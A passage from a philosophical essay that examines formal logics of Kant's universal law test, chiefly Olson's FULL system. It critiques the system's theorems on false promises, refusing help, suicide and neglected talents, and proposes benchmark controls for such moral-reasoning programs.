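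Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, applied extensions of E to a problem in population ethics, Derek Parfit's *mere addition paradox*. Everyone in population A has an excellent life. Population A+ contains the same number of people with equally good lives, and some extra people whose lives are less good but worth living. Population B is as large as A+, and everyone in it has the same quality of life, slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A. Three judgements seem plausible:

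- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
- B is better than A+, because it has a higher average and is more equal.

If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgements make B better than A, which contradicts the first. Some philosophers have therefore given up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller examined this proposal by translating the judgements into permissions and obligations. "A is better than B" becomes "given A or B, A is permitted and B is forbidden". They then varied the properties of the ranking of worlds.

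They first counted a world as best if it is at least as good as every alternative. With a transitive ranking, Isabelle proved the three judgements inconsistent. Without transitivity, Nitpick found a model in which all three hold. It also found models under two weaker conditions, one requiring only that *strict* betterness be transitive and the other only that no series of strict improvements lead back to its starting point. So one can accept the judgements without abandoning transitivity entirely. But the judgements remained inconsistent under a third weakening, which allows "equally good" to be non-transitive when differences are too small to notice.

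The result also depends on the definition of "best". If a world counts as best when no alternative is strictly better, a transitive ranking makes the judgements inconsistent only if there are finitely many worlds. Isabelle confirmed this for up to seven worlds, and the general proof had to be done by hand. With infinitely many worlds, someone could keep transitivity and all three judgements by accepting an endless series of better and better worlds. Parent and Benzmüller consider this solution questionable, because under that definition an endless series can make everything obligatory.

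## The contradiction in the will and the duty to help

Gewirth's argument depends on a premise about what every agent must value, and the second half of Kant's test needs a similar one. In the first half, the maxim itself states the purpose that a program has to check. But a man who helps nobody so that he can have more leisure would apparently still have it if everyone did the same. To find a conflict, somebody has to name an end that isn't in his maxim but that he must have simply because he has a will.

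### Ends that belong to any will

Korsgaard suggests two ends that may be essential to the will: its general effectiveness in pursuing its ends, and its freedom to adopt new ones. She calls this a sketch and leaves open how to show that they are essential. Choosing an end is difficult because one with moral content, such as concern for other people, would make the argument circular, while a theorem prover can derive nothing from a vague one. Happiness is too vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the only non-moral end that Kant thought we will by natural necessity, but each of us decides what it consists in, so no specific means strictly follows from it.

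Kleingeld relies on the means to one's present and possible future ends, so her account needs no separate essential end. Since people can't predict their future ends, what they will is, in general, the ability to achieve whatever ends they turn out to have. Kant's argument about neglected talents has the same form. The idea is plausible, but a formal version would have to cover ends that nobody has adopted yet.

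Olson's choice, being alive, is much more definite. A dead person wills nothing, so life is a precondition of willing. The premise has no moral content, and a single predicate expresses it.

### Olson's logic

Olson published the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL, in April 2026. It adds four expressions to first-order logic:

- Does(a, b) means that agent a does action b, and ¬Does(a, b) that a omits it.
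- Causes(φ, ψ) means that doing or omitting φ brings about ψ.
- Wills(a, φ) means that a is committed to making φ true.
- For(φ, ψ) is the maxim of doing or omitting φ in order to achieve ψ.

Six rules connect them:

- **R1.** If φ causes ψ, then φ → ψ.
- **R2.** Whoever wills φ does not will ¬φ.
- **R3.** If φ → ψ, then whoever wills φ also wills ψ.
- **R4.** Willing has preconditions. Olson doesn't give a full list but specifies one, R4′: whoever wills anything is alive.
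- **R5.** If For(φ, ψ) holds, the agent does φ and wills ψ.
- **R6.** If For(φ, ψ) holds, φ causes ψ.

Olson defends R6 by arguing that a rational agent must *believe* the act is a means to the purpose. The rule is stronger than that. It implies that the act really is a means, so no agent in this logic ever acts on a mistaken belief about what works.

Replacing the names in a maxim M with variables gives its law, UL(M). Under the test, M is impermissible if a contradiction follows from the background facts Γ and the suppositions that Karli wills UL(M) and also wills to act on M. Otherwise, M is permissible.

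A maxim is therefore permitted when no contradiction can be derived from it. A machine with no facts about lenders will permit false promises, and adding facts can turn a permission into a prohibition but never the reverse. In FULL, as in default logic, no general procedure can establish that a contradiction does not follow.

Olson's treatment of effectiveness improves on Singh's. In FULL, Karli can get the money without her promise having caused it, so her lie doesn't count as a success if Jan pays her out of pity. Olson also doesn't have to define effectiveness separately. The contradiction is that Karli wills both that her lie will get her the money and that it won't, which resembles the conflict of volitions in Kleingeld's account.

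### The three theorems

For the false promise, Olson assumes that somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money, that a promise to repay gets the borrower the money only if the lender believes the promise, and that lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. When Karli wills the law, she therefore wills that somebody makes a false promise, that lenders believe no promises, and that her own promise does not get her the money. By R6, she also wills that her promise does get her the money, and R2 rules out willing both.

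The second theorem concerns Korsgaard's job candidate. Karli murders Jan to be hired over her and to hold the job securely. This works only if nobody murders Karli, but the theorem assumes that another agent wants the job ahead of her, and if her maxim is a universal law, that agent kills her. Olson defends the assumption that such an agent exists by saying that Karli can never be certain there is none. That supports only the weaker claim that there *might* be one, and the contradiction doesn't follow from that.

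The third theorem is about refusing help. Karli's maxim is to help nobody in order to have time for leisure:

M = For(∀x ¬Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)).

Olson assumes that everyone wills to have leisure, and that nobody is alive unless somebody else helps them. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the law that everyone who wills to have leisure helps nobody.
2. Everyone wills to have leisure. So by R3, Karli wills that nobody helps anybody, and in particular that nobody helps her.
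3. Nobody is alive without help. So by R3 again, she wills that she is not alive.
4. By R2, she does not will that she is alive.
5. Karli also wills to act on M. By R5, acting on M involves willing to have leisure, and by R4′ whoever wills anything is alive. So acting on M implies that she is alive.
6. By R3, she therefore wills that she is alive, which contradicts step 4.

The maxim is impermissible. The universal law is indispensable here, since Karli's refusal to help others doesn't imply that others refuse to help her.

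The same is not true of the proof about false promises. By R5, acting on that maxim involves making one false promise, Karli's own. On Olson's premise about trust, a single false promise makes every lender disbelieve every promise. So the contradiction follows from Karli's willing to act on her maxim, and the proof works without the universal law or the other person who wants travel money. Olson's verdict is right, but it rests on a premise that makes even a lone lie ineffective, whereas Kant's liar was supposed to succeed because other people are honest.

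### Telling the two contradictions apart

Olson distinguishes the two contradictions by what the agent wills inconsistently. In a contradiction in conception, she wills both that her act causes her purpose and that it doesn't, which yields a perfect duty to avoid the act to the fullest extent possible. In a contradiction in the will, she wills both ψ and ¬ψ, where ψ is a precondition of willing, which yields an imperfect duty. Under these definitions, false promising and murder involve a contradiction in conception, and refusing help involves a contradiction in the will.

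The distinction corresponds to Korsgaard's. Taken literally, however, the definitions imply that every impermissible maxim involves both kinds of contradiction and yields both kinds of duty. Each definition requires that a certain pair of statements follow from the two suppositions about Karli's will. For an impermissible maxim, those suppositions and the facts are together contradictory, and in FULL, as in ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Leaving R2 out when classifying a maxim would repair this, because willing ψ and willing ¬ψ would then be a recognizable conflict from which nothing else follows.

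The classification still depends on the background facts. Suppose a programmer adds the obvious truth that only living people have leisure. Under the law, Karli helps nobody and is dead, so she has no leisure. Her refusal then happens without the leisure it was meant to bring, so by R1 it does not cause that leisure. She therefore wills both that refusing to help gets her leisure and that it doesn't. This is a contradiction in conception, so the duty to help becomes a perfect one.

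This addition fits Olson's own explanation of the proof, which is that refusing help is no longer an effective means to leisure because Karli isn't alive. Korsgaard reasoned the same way about the murdered job candidate, counting staying alive as part of having the job. If a dead person's failure to hold a job is a contradiction in conception, a dead person's lack of leisure seems to be one too.

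The result also depends on how the maxim is worded. Kleingeld describes a short version of the egoist's maxim, never to help others, and a long version, which adds that others are to help me when I need it. On her view both fail, and only the internal structure of the contradiction differs. But if Karli's purpose in FULL includes receiving help, the law defeats the purpose in her maxim, which is a contradiction in conception under Olson's definitions. The same egoist would therefore have a perfect or an imperfect duty depending on how much of her attitude the programmer wrote down.

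### Helping once, for the sake of leisure

Olson defines an obligation as the prohibition of the opposite behaviour for the same purpose:

Obl(For(φ, ψ)) means Imp(For(¬φ, ψ)).

The opposite of helping nobody is helping somebody, so the third theorem has this corollary:

Obl(For(∃x Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli))).

Karli ought to help at least one person, and her purpose in doing so ought to be to have time for leisure. A single act, such as handing a stranger a dropped glove, is enough help for her whole life.

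The duty to help includes the purpose of leisure because the definition copies it from the forbidden maxim. But helping people normally takes time, so suppose we add to the file that helping others does not cause the helper to have leisure. By R6, willing to help for the sake of leisure involves willing that helping causes leisure, and by R3 it now also involves willing that helping does not cause leisure. Helping for the sake of leisure is therefore impermissible, although the corollary makes it obligatory.

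Olson also says that a contradiction in the will requires the agent to adopt the necessary end ψ, which in this proof is Karli's own life. Kant's duty of beneficence is to make other people's happiness one's end, but the derivation never refers to anyone else's happiness.

A more general objection applies to the definition of obligation. Duindam, in *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant’s Formula of Universal Law*, endorses Allen Wood's point that forbidding a principled refusal to help does not make helping obligatory, because a person may have no principle on the matter. The same gap appears in FULL. If Karli never helps anyone, but not for the sake of any goal, she does not act on For(¬φ, ψ) and so breaks no prohibition. Yet Olson reads the corollary as "karli must help some agent(s)". That reading needs a further rule that an agent must act on either a maxim or its opposite, and people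 often act on neither.

Karli can also escape by changing her purpose. Suppose she refuses to help anyone in order to complete her stamp collection. Olson's substitution turns this into the law that everyone who wills to complete a stamp collection helps nobody. Most people don't collect stamps, so they can go on helping Karli. No contradiction follows, and FULL permits the refusal. The proof about leisure succeeded only because of the assumption that everybody wants leisure. Kleingeld's short maxim has no stated purpose, so its law covers everyone, and she counts it as an advantage of her interpretation that maxims need not include a purpose.

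People who accept the duty to help still disagree about how much help it requires. As Wilson (2017) describes the debate, Thomas Hill holds that we may sometimes pass up a chance to help merely because we would rather do something else. Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman deny this, holding that the duty is wide only because it doesn't specify particular actions for all circumstances. A formalization of Hill's view would need a quantifier such as "on enough occasions". A formalization of Timmermann and Herman's view might be a default rule that requires helping whenever there is a chance to, unless another obligation prevents it. Olson's quantifier, "at least one person", is weaker than either formalization.

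Some philosophers conclude that no such derivation can work. Kahn (2014), in *Can Positive Duties be Derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law?*, argues that both an intuitive and a more rigorous version of the standard derivation fail. *Why Positive Duties cannot Be Derived from Kant’s Formula of Universal Law* (2022) argues that even if the formula yields duties to omit actions, it yields no duties to perform actions or to adopt maxims.

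Duindam replies by using the test to ask whether Karli could rationally *fail* to will a world in which everyone is beneficent, rather than whether she could will a world without beneficence.

1. Every rational agent has the general end that her particular ends be achieved, including those she will adopt later.
2. Other people's beneficence is a necessary means to at least some of them.
3. Whoever wills an end must will the necessary means or give up the end, and nobody can give up the end in step 1 while remaining an agent.
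4. So Karli cannot rationally fail to will that everyone adopt the happiness of others as an end, and "everyone" includes her.

In Olson's notation, the usual test checks Wills(karli, ¬p) for a contradiction, while Duindam's checks ¬Wills(karli, p). Only the second would give a positive duty. That duty also has the right content, since it requires a person to adopt an end rather than perform a set number of good deeds, and what they must do for that end can vary with their means.

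However, step 2 is too weak to support step 4. Karli's ends require only that enough other people help her, so a world in which everyone but Karli is beneficent would serve them equally well. Duindam can answer that the test offers only universal ends to choose from, but then the duty applies to Karli because of that restriction, not because she needs help. A second problem is that Kant's formula limits the maxims on which one may act, and doesn't obviously require anyone to adopt every maxim that they couldn't fail to will.

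### Past help and the self-sufficient agent

Olson's premise about needing help does not specify when the help is needed. Its defence is that people need care when they are infants and doctors when they are ill. But Karli, at thirty, already meets the condition, because somebody fed her when she was a baby. If the law against helping takes effect today, she can will it and still be alive.

FULL avoids this only because its laws have no dates either. A law that nobody helps anybody covers Karli's infancy too, so under it she would never have grown up. Duindam also remarks that nobody would survive infancy in a world of total non-beneficence. But this argument proves more than Kant wanted, because he held that the human race could subsist under such a law, and it could not subsist for long if every baby starved. Kleingeld suggests that Kant was imagining a world of only adults. In that world,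 help in infancy can't supply the contradiction.

Adding times to the logic would also correct a mistake about self-sacrifice. Suppose that Karli pushes Jan out of the path of a train, knowing that it will kill her instead. Acting on her maxim implies that she dies, but by R4′ it also implies that she is alive. By R3 she wills both, so FULL forbids the rescue even without universalizing the maxim. Adding times would remove the conflict, since she is alive when she wills the rescue and dead afterwards.

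But the same correction invalidates the third theorem. If Karli needs to be alive only while she is willing something, she can will a law under which she later dies because no one helps her. She must be alive in order to will, but it doesn't follow that she wills to go on living. To restore the theorem, a programmer needs an end that concerns the future, such as Kleingeld's general ability to achieve whatever ends one comes to have. The premise about help would then be that every adult may come to have ends that require help. An end that strong might forbid the rescue again, because Karli gives up her future ends along with her life. When Kleingeld applies the idea to laws of violence, she adds that the victims' deaths would not depend on their consent, which suggests one way to exempt a rescuer.

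The hardest case for any version of the test is a person who neither gives help nor wants it. She is healthy and highly skilled, and she would rather fail, or even die, than accept help. Kantians have three replies.

- Nobody is that self-sufficient. Duindam cites Herman and O'Neill for the claim that people probably couldn't pursue even independence from others without help.
- She can't know that she will stay that way. Her future ends are unpredictable, and so is what they will require.
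- If she keeps ends that require help while rejecting help, she is irrational. Kleingeld thinks that her maxim would no longer be self-interested, and that making it her highest end would probably count as what Kant called a passion, a form of evil.

These replies work against someone who is merely counting on good luck, but less well against someone who would really give up each end as soon as it required help. Duindam's version of the hypothetical imperative explicitly allows this, since a person may either will the means or abandon the end. She may not abandon the general end of achieving her ends, but she can satisfy it by having fewer of them. To rule her out, the programmer has to add that nobody may give up certain particular ends, and she disputes that "staying alive, with help if necessary" is one of them.

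### Willing all the facts

R3 causes the most serious difficulty. In standard modal logics, a rule of this form applies only when φ → ψ is a theorem of the logic. No theorem of logic connects false promises with disbelief, or help with survival, so Olson's proofs apply R3 to conditionals that follow from the background facts. But an ordinary conditional is true whenever its second part is true. If ψ is any background fact, φ → ψ follows for every φ, and so, by R3, whoever wills anything wills ψ.

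Olson doesn't discuss the consequences, but they can be derived from the printed rules in a few lines. Suppose Karli plans to work in order to have travel money, and the file records that she has none yet.

1. By R5, acting on her maxim implies that she works. By R6 and R1, it implies that if she works, she has the money. So it implies that she has the money.
2. By R3, in willing to act on the maxim she wills that she has the money.
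3. It is a fact that she has no money. So by R3, she also wills that she has none.
4. By R2, this is a contradiction, and the maxim is impermissible.

The argument never uses the universal law, and it applies to any maxim whose purpose is unmet according to the facts. People usually act for purposes they haven't achieved yet, so a file that recorded this would forbid almost everything.

Attaching dates to the facts would remove this conflict, since Karli can lack money today and have it next month, but a second conflict would remain. If Bob wants travel money and isn't working for it, the law corresponding to Karli's maxim is false in the actual world. By R3, she wills that the law is false, while the test supposes that she wills the law. So a maxim is impermissible if even one person does not already act on it. The point of the test is to imagine a world that differs from ours, but unrestricted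 R3 turns every such difference into a contradiction.

Honest borrowing also fails the test. Suppose one man, Bob, has made a false promise to repay. By the premise about trust, no lender believes any promise to repay, so no such promise gets anyone travel money. Now Karli sincerely promises to repay Jan. By R6 she wills that her promise will get her the money, and by R3 she wills the fact that it won't. Her will is therefore contradictory, and the same argument makes it wrong for everybody else to borrow honestly once Bob has lied.

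One possible repair is to divide the file into two parts. One part, L, would contain the general facts that remain true in the imagined world, such as how lenders respond to widespread lying and what human beings need. The other would contain facts about the present situation, such as Karli's empty purse and Bob's lie. R3 would then apply only when φ → ψ follows from L and the rules of the logic. The proof about refusing help would still work, as long as both of its premises belong to L.

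Karli's plan to work now passes. A model with two worlds shows that no contradiction follows. In the actual world, she has no money and Bob is idle. In the world she wills, everyone who wants travel money works for it, and she has the money she wanted. The honest promise also passes, because Bob's lie is no longer among the things she wills. Someone still has to decide which facts belong in L, and the third theorem would no longer follow if "everyone wills to have leisure" were moved out of it.

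The repair does not change the premise about trust, under which one lie destroys all belief. Olson acknowledges the underlying limitation, citing Powers's point that promising survives occasional violations, and says that future work will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most" as well as "all" and "some". Olson also plans to add a semantics for intentional action and a fuller account of causation, since R1 gives only one consequence of a causal claim.

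With "most", the premise might be that lenders believe promises to repay only if most of those promises are honest. Lenders would then still believe such promises if Karli alone lied, so the contradiction would have to come from the universal law, as Kant intended. But her law applies only to people who want money to travel. If most borrowers want it for rent or medicine and pay it back, most promises remain honest even when every traveller lies, and Karli's maxim passes the test. To make it fail, the programmer must either widen her purpose to getting money for anything or assume that lenders judge travel loans separately.

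## Kant's four examples as a benchmark

Olson's theorems cover two of Kant's four examples, the false promise and the refusal to help, but not suicide or neglected talents. The full set looks like a ready-made benchmark because Kant supplied the expected answers. All four maxims should fail the test. Suicide and the false promise should fail through a contradiction in conception, and neglected talents and the refusal to help through a contradiction in the will.

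Sorting the premises of each argument is useful because a program can reach the right answer from bad premises. Some premises are logical, some are empirical, some concern natural purposes, and some state what a rational agent must will.

Kant's argument against false promises needs two empirical premises, that people notice when everyone in need lies and that lenders don't lend on a promise they disbelieve. The rest of the argument applies logic to the borrower's intention of getting money by promising. The argument against refusing to help others needs an empirical premise, that anyone may some day need help, and a premise about rational willing, that nobody can will to go without help when they need it. Neither argument mentions natural purposes, but the arguments about suicide and neglected talents both do.

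### Suicide

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a man whose misfortunes have left him without hope. The argument against the man's maxim has five steps.

1. His maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more ill than it promises pleasure. (A description of the maxim.)
2. As a law, self-love leads everyone in that position to end their life. (Logical.)
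3. The function of self-love is to further life. (Natural purpose.)
4. No nature can contain a law by which a feeling works against its own function. (Natural purpose.)
5. So no nature can contain this law. (Logical.)

The argument contains no premise about how people behave. A programmer could enter steps 3 and 4 as premises, and a prover would derive step 5 immediately, but both premises are open to doubt.

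Perhaps the function of self-love is to steer us towards what is agreeable and away from what is bad. The man already treats it that way in his maxim, where he weighs ill against pleasure. If a programmer replaces step 3 with this account, self-love fulfills that function in the universalized world and the contradiction disappears.

Step 4 is too strict. Korsgaard connects this step with Kant's principle that nature assigns each purpose to whatever is best adapted to it. But the thing best adapted to a purpose can still sometimes defeat it. A fever helps the body fight infection and occasionally kills the patient. Self-love that keeps most people alive might likewise be the best protection available, even if by a law of nature it ended some lives.

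Given the two premises, universalizing also adds little to the argument. *About the Groundwork* questions why the man would mind if everyone in his position did the same. The fault seems to lie in using self-love against its purpose, which he does whether or not anyone joins him. A defender of Kant could reply that a single misuse is only a malfunction, whereas a law of misuse would build the malfunction into nature. That difference is real, but it gives the man no reason to object, because he can will a nature without the instinct.

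Stapleford argues that Korsgaard misunderstands the role of teleology in Kant's test. If that is right, the natural-purpose argument may be a more faithful reading of Kant than she allows, but someone would still have to supply step 3 to a program.

On the practical reading, the maxim passes. In a world with two people, one of whom faces a future with more ill than pleasure, the law holds if that person ends his life. His act causes him to escape the ill. The result is the same with more people, because one person's escape doesn't depend on what the others do.

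Redescribing the man's purpose as happiness doesn't make the law the source of the contradiction. The dead aren't happy, so his act would defeat that purpose in the actual world too.

Olson's rule R4′, that whoever wills anything is alive, looks made for this case. Call the man m and write his maxim as

For(Does(m, endLife(m)), FreeOfMisery(m)).

If we add the fact that whoever ends their life is not alive, FULL forbids the maxim because being dead conflicts with being alive, the same conflict that made it forbid Karli to save Jan from the train. The prohibition again does not depend on the law, and adding dates would remove both the conflict and the prohibition. The conflict also proves too much, since the file now implies that nobody ever acts on the maxim.

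A proof that did use the law would have a different problem. FULL leaves out circumstances, so under its law everyone who wills to be free of misery, which is almost everybody, ends their life. Kant's law covered only people with a bleak future, so a contradiction that depended on universal extinction would not apply to it.

Several Kantians have looked for other premises. Korsgaard thinks the duty not to kill oneself depends on ends we must not act against, and that such ends can come from a contradiction in the will but not from one in conception. This would give the right verdict through a different part of the test than Kant used.

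Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, proposes that a maxim, as a universal law, must be consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency. This standard offers a common basis for the two overlooked examples, since suicide destroys a rational agent and neglecting one's talents weakens one. However, both acts have these effects even if nobody else does the same, so a formal version would have to show what making the maxim a universal law adds.

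In *No King and No Torture*, Uleman argues, without appealing to natural purposes, that a universalized suicide maxim undermines every basis for practical law, including both the value of free rational willing and the ordinary attachments that give people prudential reasons. This has some force, because threats and rewards have less influence on people who are prepared to end their lives when things go badly. But the maxim applies only to people whose prospects are bad, and everyone else keeps their attachments. The argument also requires that a rational agent will the existence of a community under moral law. If that is a premise about rationality, it comes close to the moral content that Korsgaard wanted to keep out.

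### Neglected talents

Kant's argument about talents can be set out in the same way.

1. A world in which everyone lets their talents rust could exist. (Empirical, and Kant grants it.)
2. Talents are useful for all sorts of aims. (Empirical.)
3. Talents are given to us for those aims. (Natural purpose.)
4. So a rational being necessarily wills that all its faculties be developed. (Rational willing.)
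5. So it cannot will that everyone neglect them. (Logical.)

Step 3 may not be necessary to the argument. According to the notes in Allen Wood's translation of Kant, the words "and given" first appear in the 1786 edition. In the 1785 edition, Kant wrote only that talents are useful.

Step 4 is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has the time or energy to develop every talent, and that rationality seems to require only that we choose sensibly among them. It also raises a more damaging objection. If reason already requires Karli to develop her talents, neglecting them is irrational whatever anyone else does, and there is no need to universalize her maxim.

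A formal version makes this easy to see. The most promising premise is that willing requires some developed capacity, since an agent who could do nothing could hardly will an end as opposed to wishing for it. Add this to FULL as a further case of R4, along with the fact that nobody who develops no talent has a developed capacity. Karli's maxim is

M = For(∀x ¬Does(karli, develop(x)), Pleasure(karli)).

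1. Acting on M implies that Karli develops no talent, so she has no developed capacity.
2. Acting on M also implies that she wills to have pleasure, so she has a developed capacity.
3. By R3, in willing to act on M she wills both that she has such a capacity and that she has none. R2 rules this out, so M is impermissible.

The proof doesn't use the supposition that Karli wills a law under which everyone neglects their talents, so a programmer could delete that supposition and Isabelle or any other proof checker would still accept an encoding of these three steps.

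The premises also imply that nobody acts on M, although many people are idle. Idle people learned to walk and talk as children, but have made little effort since. Once the file allows for this, they have the capacities that willing requires, and the contradiction disappears.

Korsgaard suggests two ends, the will's general effectiveness and its freedom to adopt new ends. Both avoid this mistake because they concern the future, and Karli's childhood skills may not be enough for what she wants later. But if she must will to be effective later, her own neglect already conflicts with that.

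The Stanford entry points out that such a conflict isn't in itself immoral, because failing to take the means to your ends is irrational but not always wrong. A Kantian could reply that nobody can give up this particular end, so the command to develop the means to it is unconditional. If so, the duty follows from the necessary end alone, without the formula of universal law.

In the entry's own reconstruction, the result depends on universalizing. The reconstruction assumes that everyone necessarily wills their own happiness, and that normal human happiness requires other people's talents as well as one's own. Suppose Karli inherits a fortune, has a gift for the piano and prefers to spend her days listening to recordings. She can neglect her gift and still enjoy herself. But if everyone neglected all their talents, she would have no pianists to listen to and nobody to cook her dinner. Since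 she wills the means to her happiness, she cannot will this neglect as a universal law.

This argument is better, but it changes the duty. Kant classed developing one's talents as a duty to oneself, whereas the conflict here comes from Karli's dependence on other people, as it does when she refuses to help. The argument also depends on the word "normal". Someone who is happy lying in the sun and eating fruit could will a world much like the one Kant grants could exist. To exclude that person, a programmer would need a list of what normal happiness includes.

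Suicide and neglected talents are Kant's two examples of duties to oneself, which probably explains why the practical reading has trouble with them. Universalizing a maxim changes what other people do, so it can thwart the agent's purpose only if that purpose depends on them. Getting a loan depends on other people, but escaping misery through suicide doesn't. Kant criticized the golden rule for yielding no duties to oneself, and his own formula has much the same gap on the practical reading.

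### Six systems and five cases

The table adds murder to Kant's four examples because the readings of "contradiction" differ most on violence. "Sketched" means an author gave the steps in words, for this case or a close parallel, without a formal proof. "Derived for the wrong reason" means a proof succeeds without the premise it should depend on. "Not attempted" means the system includes no derivation of the case.

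| System | Suicide | False promise | Neglected talents | Refused help | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroy | not attempted | not derivable | not attempted | not attempted | not derivable |
| Powers | not attempted | sketched | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
| Hooker and Kim | not attempted | sketched (through theft) | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
| Singh | not attempted | sketched (lying: derived for the wrong reason) | not attempted | not attempted | sketched |
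| Diekmann | not attempted | not attempted (theft only) | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
| Olson | not attempted | derived for the wrong reason | not attempted | derived | derived |

Kroy's "not derivable" entries rely on Singh's tests. His formula excludes only double standards, so more work on the individual cases wouldn't help.

Singh's entry for murder needs explaining because the paper's introduction gives "murder is wrong" as an example of what the system can prove, but the paper includes no such proof. Instead, it offers an argument about a parent who kills a crying child in order to sleep. In willing to sleep, the parent wills to be alive, and if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother could have killed her in infancy, so the law would be relevant to her even as an adult. But the parent knows that she survived infancy, so the argument works only if the law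 also applies to the past. If it does, the same reasoning gives the welcome result that nearly any violence against infants is self-defeating for anyone who survived infancy, though the explanation is rather odd.

Olson's two "derived" entries also deserve some caution. Both proofs use the universal law, as they should, but they also rely on the unrestricted form of R3.

### What four known answers can test

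All four expected answers are "forbidden", so a program that printed "forbidden" for every input would score full marks. Singh's axiom, as printed, would do nearly that well, since it prohibits every well-formed maxim. Asking for the kind of contradiction makes the benchmark only slightly harder, because someone who knew only that there are two examples of each kind would classify all four correctly by guessing one time in six.

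The programmer also knows the correct verdicts in advance and writes the background facts by hand. If a proof fails, the programmer can make it succeed by adding a premise, such as one about the function of self-love. A correct verdict therefore shows only that some set of premises leads to it, which is true of any verdict. The benchmark is informative only if someone defends the premises independently of the verdict. The facts about lenders meet that standard better than the function of self-love does.

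The benchmark's answers are also open to some doubt. Many people reject Kant's view that suicide to escape misery is always wrong, and they might see it as an advantage of the practical reading that it lets the maxim pass. For them, agreement with the benchmark measures only fidelity to Kant.

Even a formalization that aims to be faithful to Kant may not need to get these results from this formula. After the examples, Kant comments on how duties relate to his single principle, using the word *Abteilung*, "partitioning", in the German text. Some editors correct it to *Ableitung*, "derivation", by swapping two letters. Wood finds the correction doubtful, partly because the rest of the paragraph is about classifying duties. If he is right, Kant is not claiming in this remark that he has just derived four duties.

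Wood also notes that in the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, beneficence is the only ethical duty that Kant connects with the formula of universal law. Kant bases the duties concerning suicide and talents on the formula of humanity. He treats promises as a matter of law, and denies that it is possible or necessary to prove that people ought to keep them. Computer scientists have nevertheless attempted the false promise more often than any of the other three examples.

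The examples are still useful for finding faults if each has controls. A tester can delete the universal law and check that the proof fails. A tester can also pair each forbidden maxim with an innocent one and run both on the same background facts, preferably written by someone who has not seen the maxims. The false promise would go with honest borrowing, neglected talents with a free afternoon, and suicide with dying to save someone. Olson's system would fail at least two of these controls, because it can forbid honest borrowing and self-sacrifice.

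## Maxims the test gets wrong

A wrong verdict may come from the input facts, the encoding of the maxim, the chosen reading of "contradiction", or Kant's test itself. One way to find the cause is to change one of these and run the case again. If better facts or a better encoding corrects the verdict without causing errors elsewhere, the test isn't the cause.

Singh mentions a case in which the wrong verdict comes from how the test is interpreted. Some critics worry that the test forbids the maxim "I will marry a man because I want to spend my life with him", since no more children would be born if all men acted on it. Kantians often reply by rewording the maxim as "when I love a man, I will marry him". But the original wording also passes on the practical reading, because a couple can spend their lives together in a world without births. The critics got their verdict by counting any bad outcome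 as a contradiction.

The table sorts this case and seven others by their main cause.

| Maxim | Wrong verdict | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Marry a man, to spend my life with him | forbidden | reading of "contradiction" |
| Play tennis at ten on Sunday, because the courts are empty then | forbidden | encoding |
| Buy clockwork trains and never sell them | forbidden | the test itself |
| Prepare hard, to be hired over a rival | forbidden | supplied facts |
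| Lie to the police, to save people from being killed | forbidden | the test itself |
| Hurt somebody, to enjoy their suffering | permitted | reading of "contradiction" |
| Make a false promise in rare circumstances | permitted | encoding |
| Lie whenever it pays | permitted | the test itself |

Singh's axiom, as printed, would also forbid all the innocent maxims here if someone declared them well-formed, but that would result from an encoding error unrelated to their content.

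### Empty courts and clockwork trains

Suppose a town has four tennis courts and sixty players. If all sixty turn up at ten on Sunday because the courts are empty then, the courts won't be empty, so on the practical reading the maxim defeats its own purpose. On the logical reading, the result depends on whether the maxim is to go to the courts or to play, because all sixty can go at ten but they can't all play.

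The player presumably means to play only if a court is free, and adding that condition seems to repair the maxim. Under the new law, the first to arrive take the courts and the others come back later. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* recommends such conditional clauses and claims that they don't let wrong maxims through elsewhere. A program would still need to represent the order of arrival. If it checked the condition once for everybody, it would find four free courts and send all sixty players to them.

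Liars can use such clauses too, for instance by making false promises only if lenders still believe them. The paper's claim is about *appropriate* clauses. A person can see that "if a court is free" is appropriate and "if lenders are still trusting" isn't, but a program needs a rule to tell them apart. Forschler's comparison of probabilities, which separated careful drivers from free-riders, might provide that rule.

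The maxim about trains is harder to repair. If everyone buys clockwork trains and never sells them, nobody can buy one, so the maxim fails on both the logical and the practical readings. One repair is to test buying and not selling separately. Everyone could buy trains, and everyone could refrain from selling them, so the collector may do both.

But the same repair also makes the test permit the false promise. Everyone could promise to repay a loan, and everyone could keep their money next month, yet the test is supposed to forbid promising to repay and then keeping the money. To treat the two cases differently, the program needs the moral knowledge that a promise to repay creates an obligation to pay, while buying a train creates no obligation to sell one.

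O'Neill proposed testing a maxim together with its contrary, and treating both as merely permissible if neither can be a universal law. The collector's maxim of buying trains and never selling them fails the test, but so does selling trains and never buying any, because there would be no buyers. The collector's maxim is therefore permissible. The false promise remains forbidden, because everyone could refrain from false promises. The method works only if the programmer picks the right contrary. Olson forms opposites by negation, and the negation of "buy and never sell" is "don't buy, or sell sometimes". Everyone could do that, so this contrary would make the collector's maxim forbidden.

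### Preparing to beat a rival

Suppose Karli prepares hard for an interview in order to be hired over Jan. With j for the job, her maxim in FULL is

For(Does(karli, prepare(j)), HiredOver(karli, j, jan)).

Olson's operation turns it into the law that everyone who wills to be hired over somebody for a job prepares for that job:

∀a₁∀a₂∀j₁ (Wills(a₁, HiredOver(a₁, j₁, a₂)) → Does(a₁, prepare(j₁))).

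Now suppose that the file contains three facts, all of which also hold in the imagined world:

- **F1.** Jan wills to be hired over Karli.
- **F2.** Preparing for a job causes whoever does it to be hired over any rival.
- **F3.** Two people can't each be hired over the other.

These facts are consistent as long as only one of the two prepares. The test then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the law. By F1 and R3, she wills that Jan prepares.
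2. By F2 and R1, if Jan prepares, Jan is hired over Karli. So by R3, Karli wills that Jan is hired over her.
3. By F3, she therefore wills that she is not hired over Jan.
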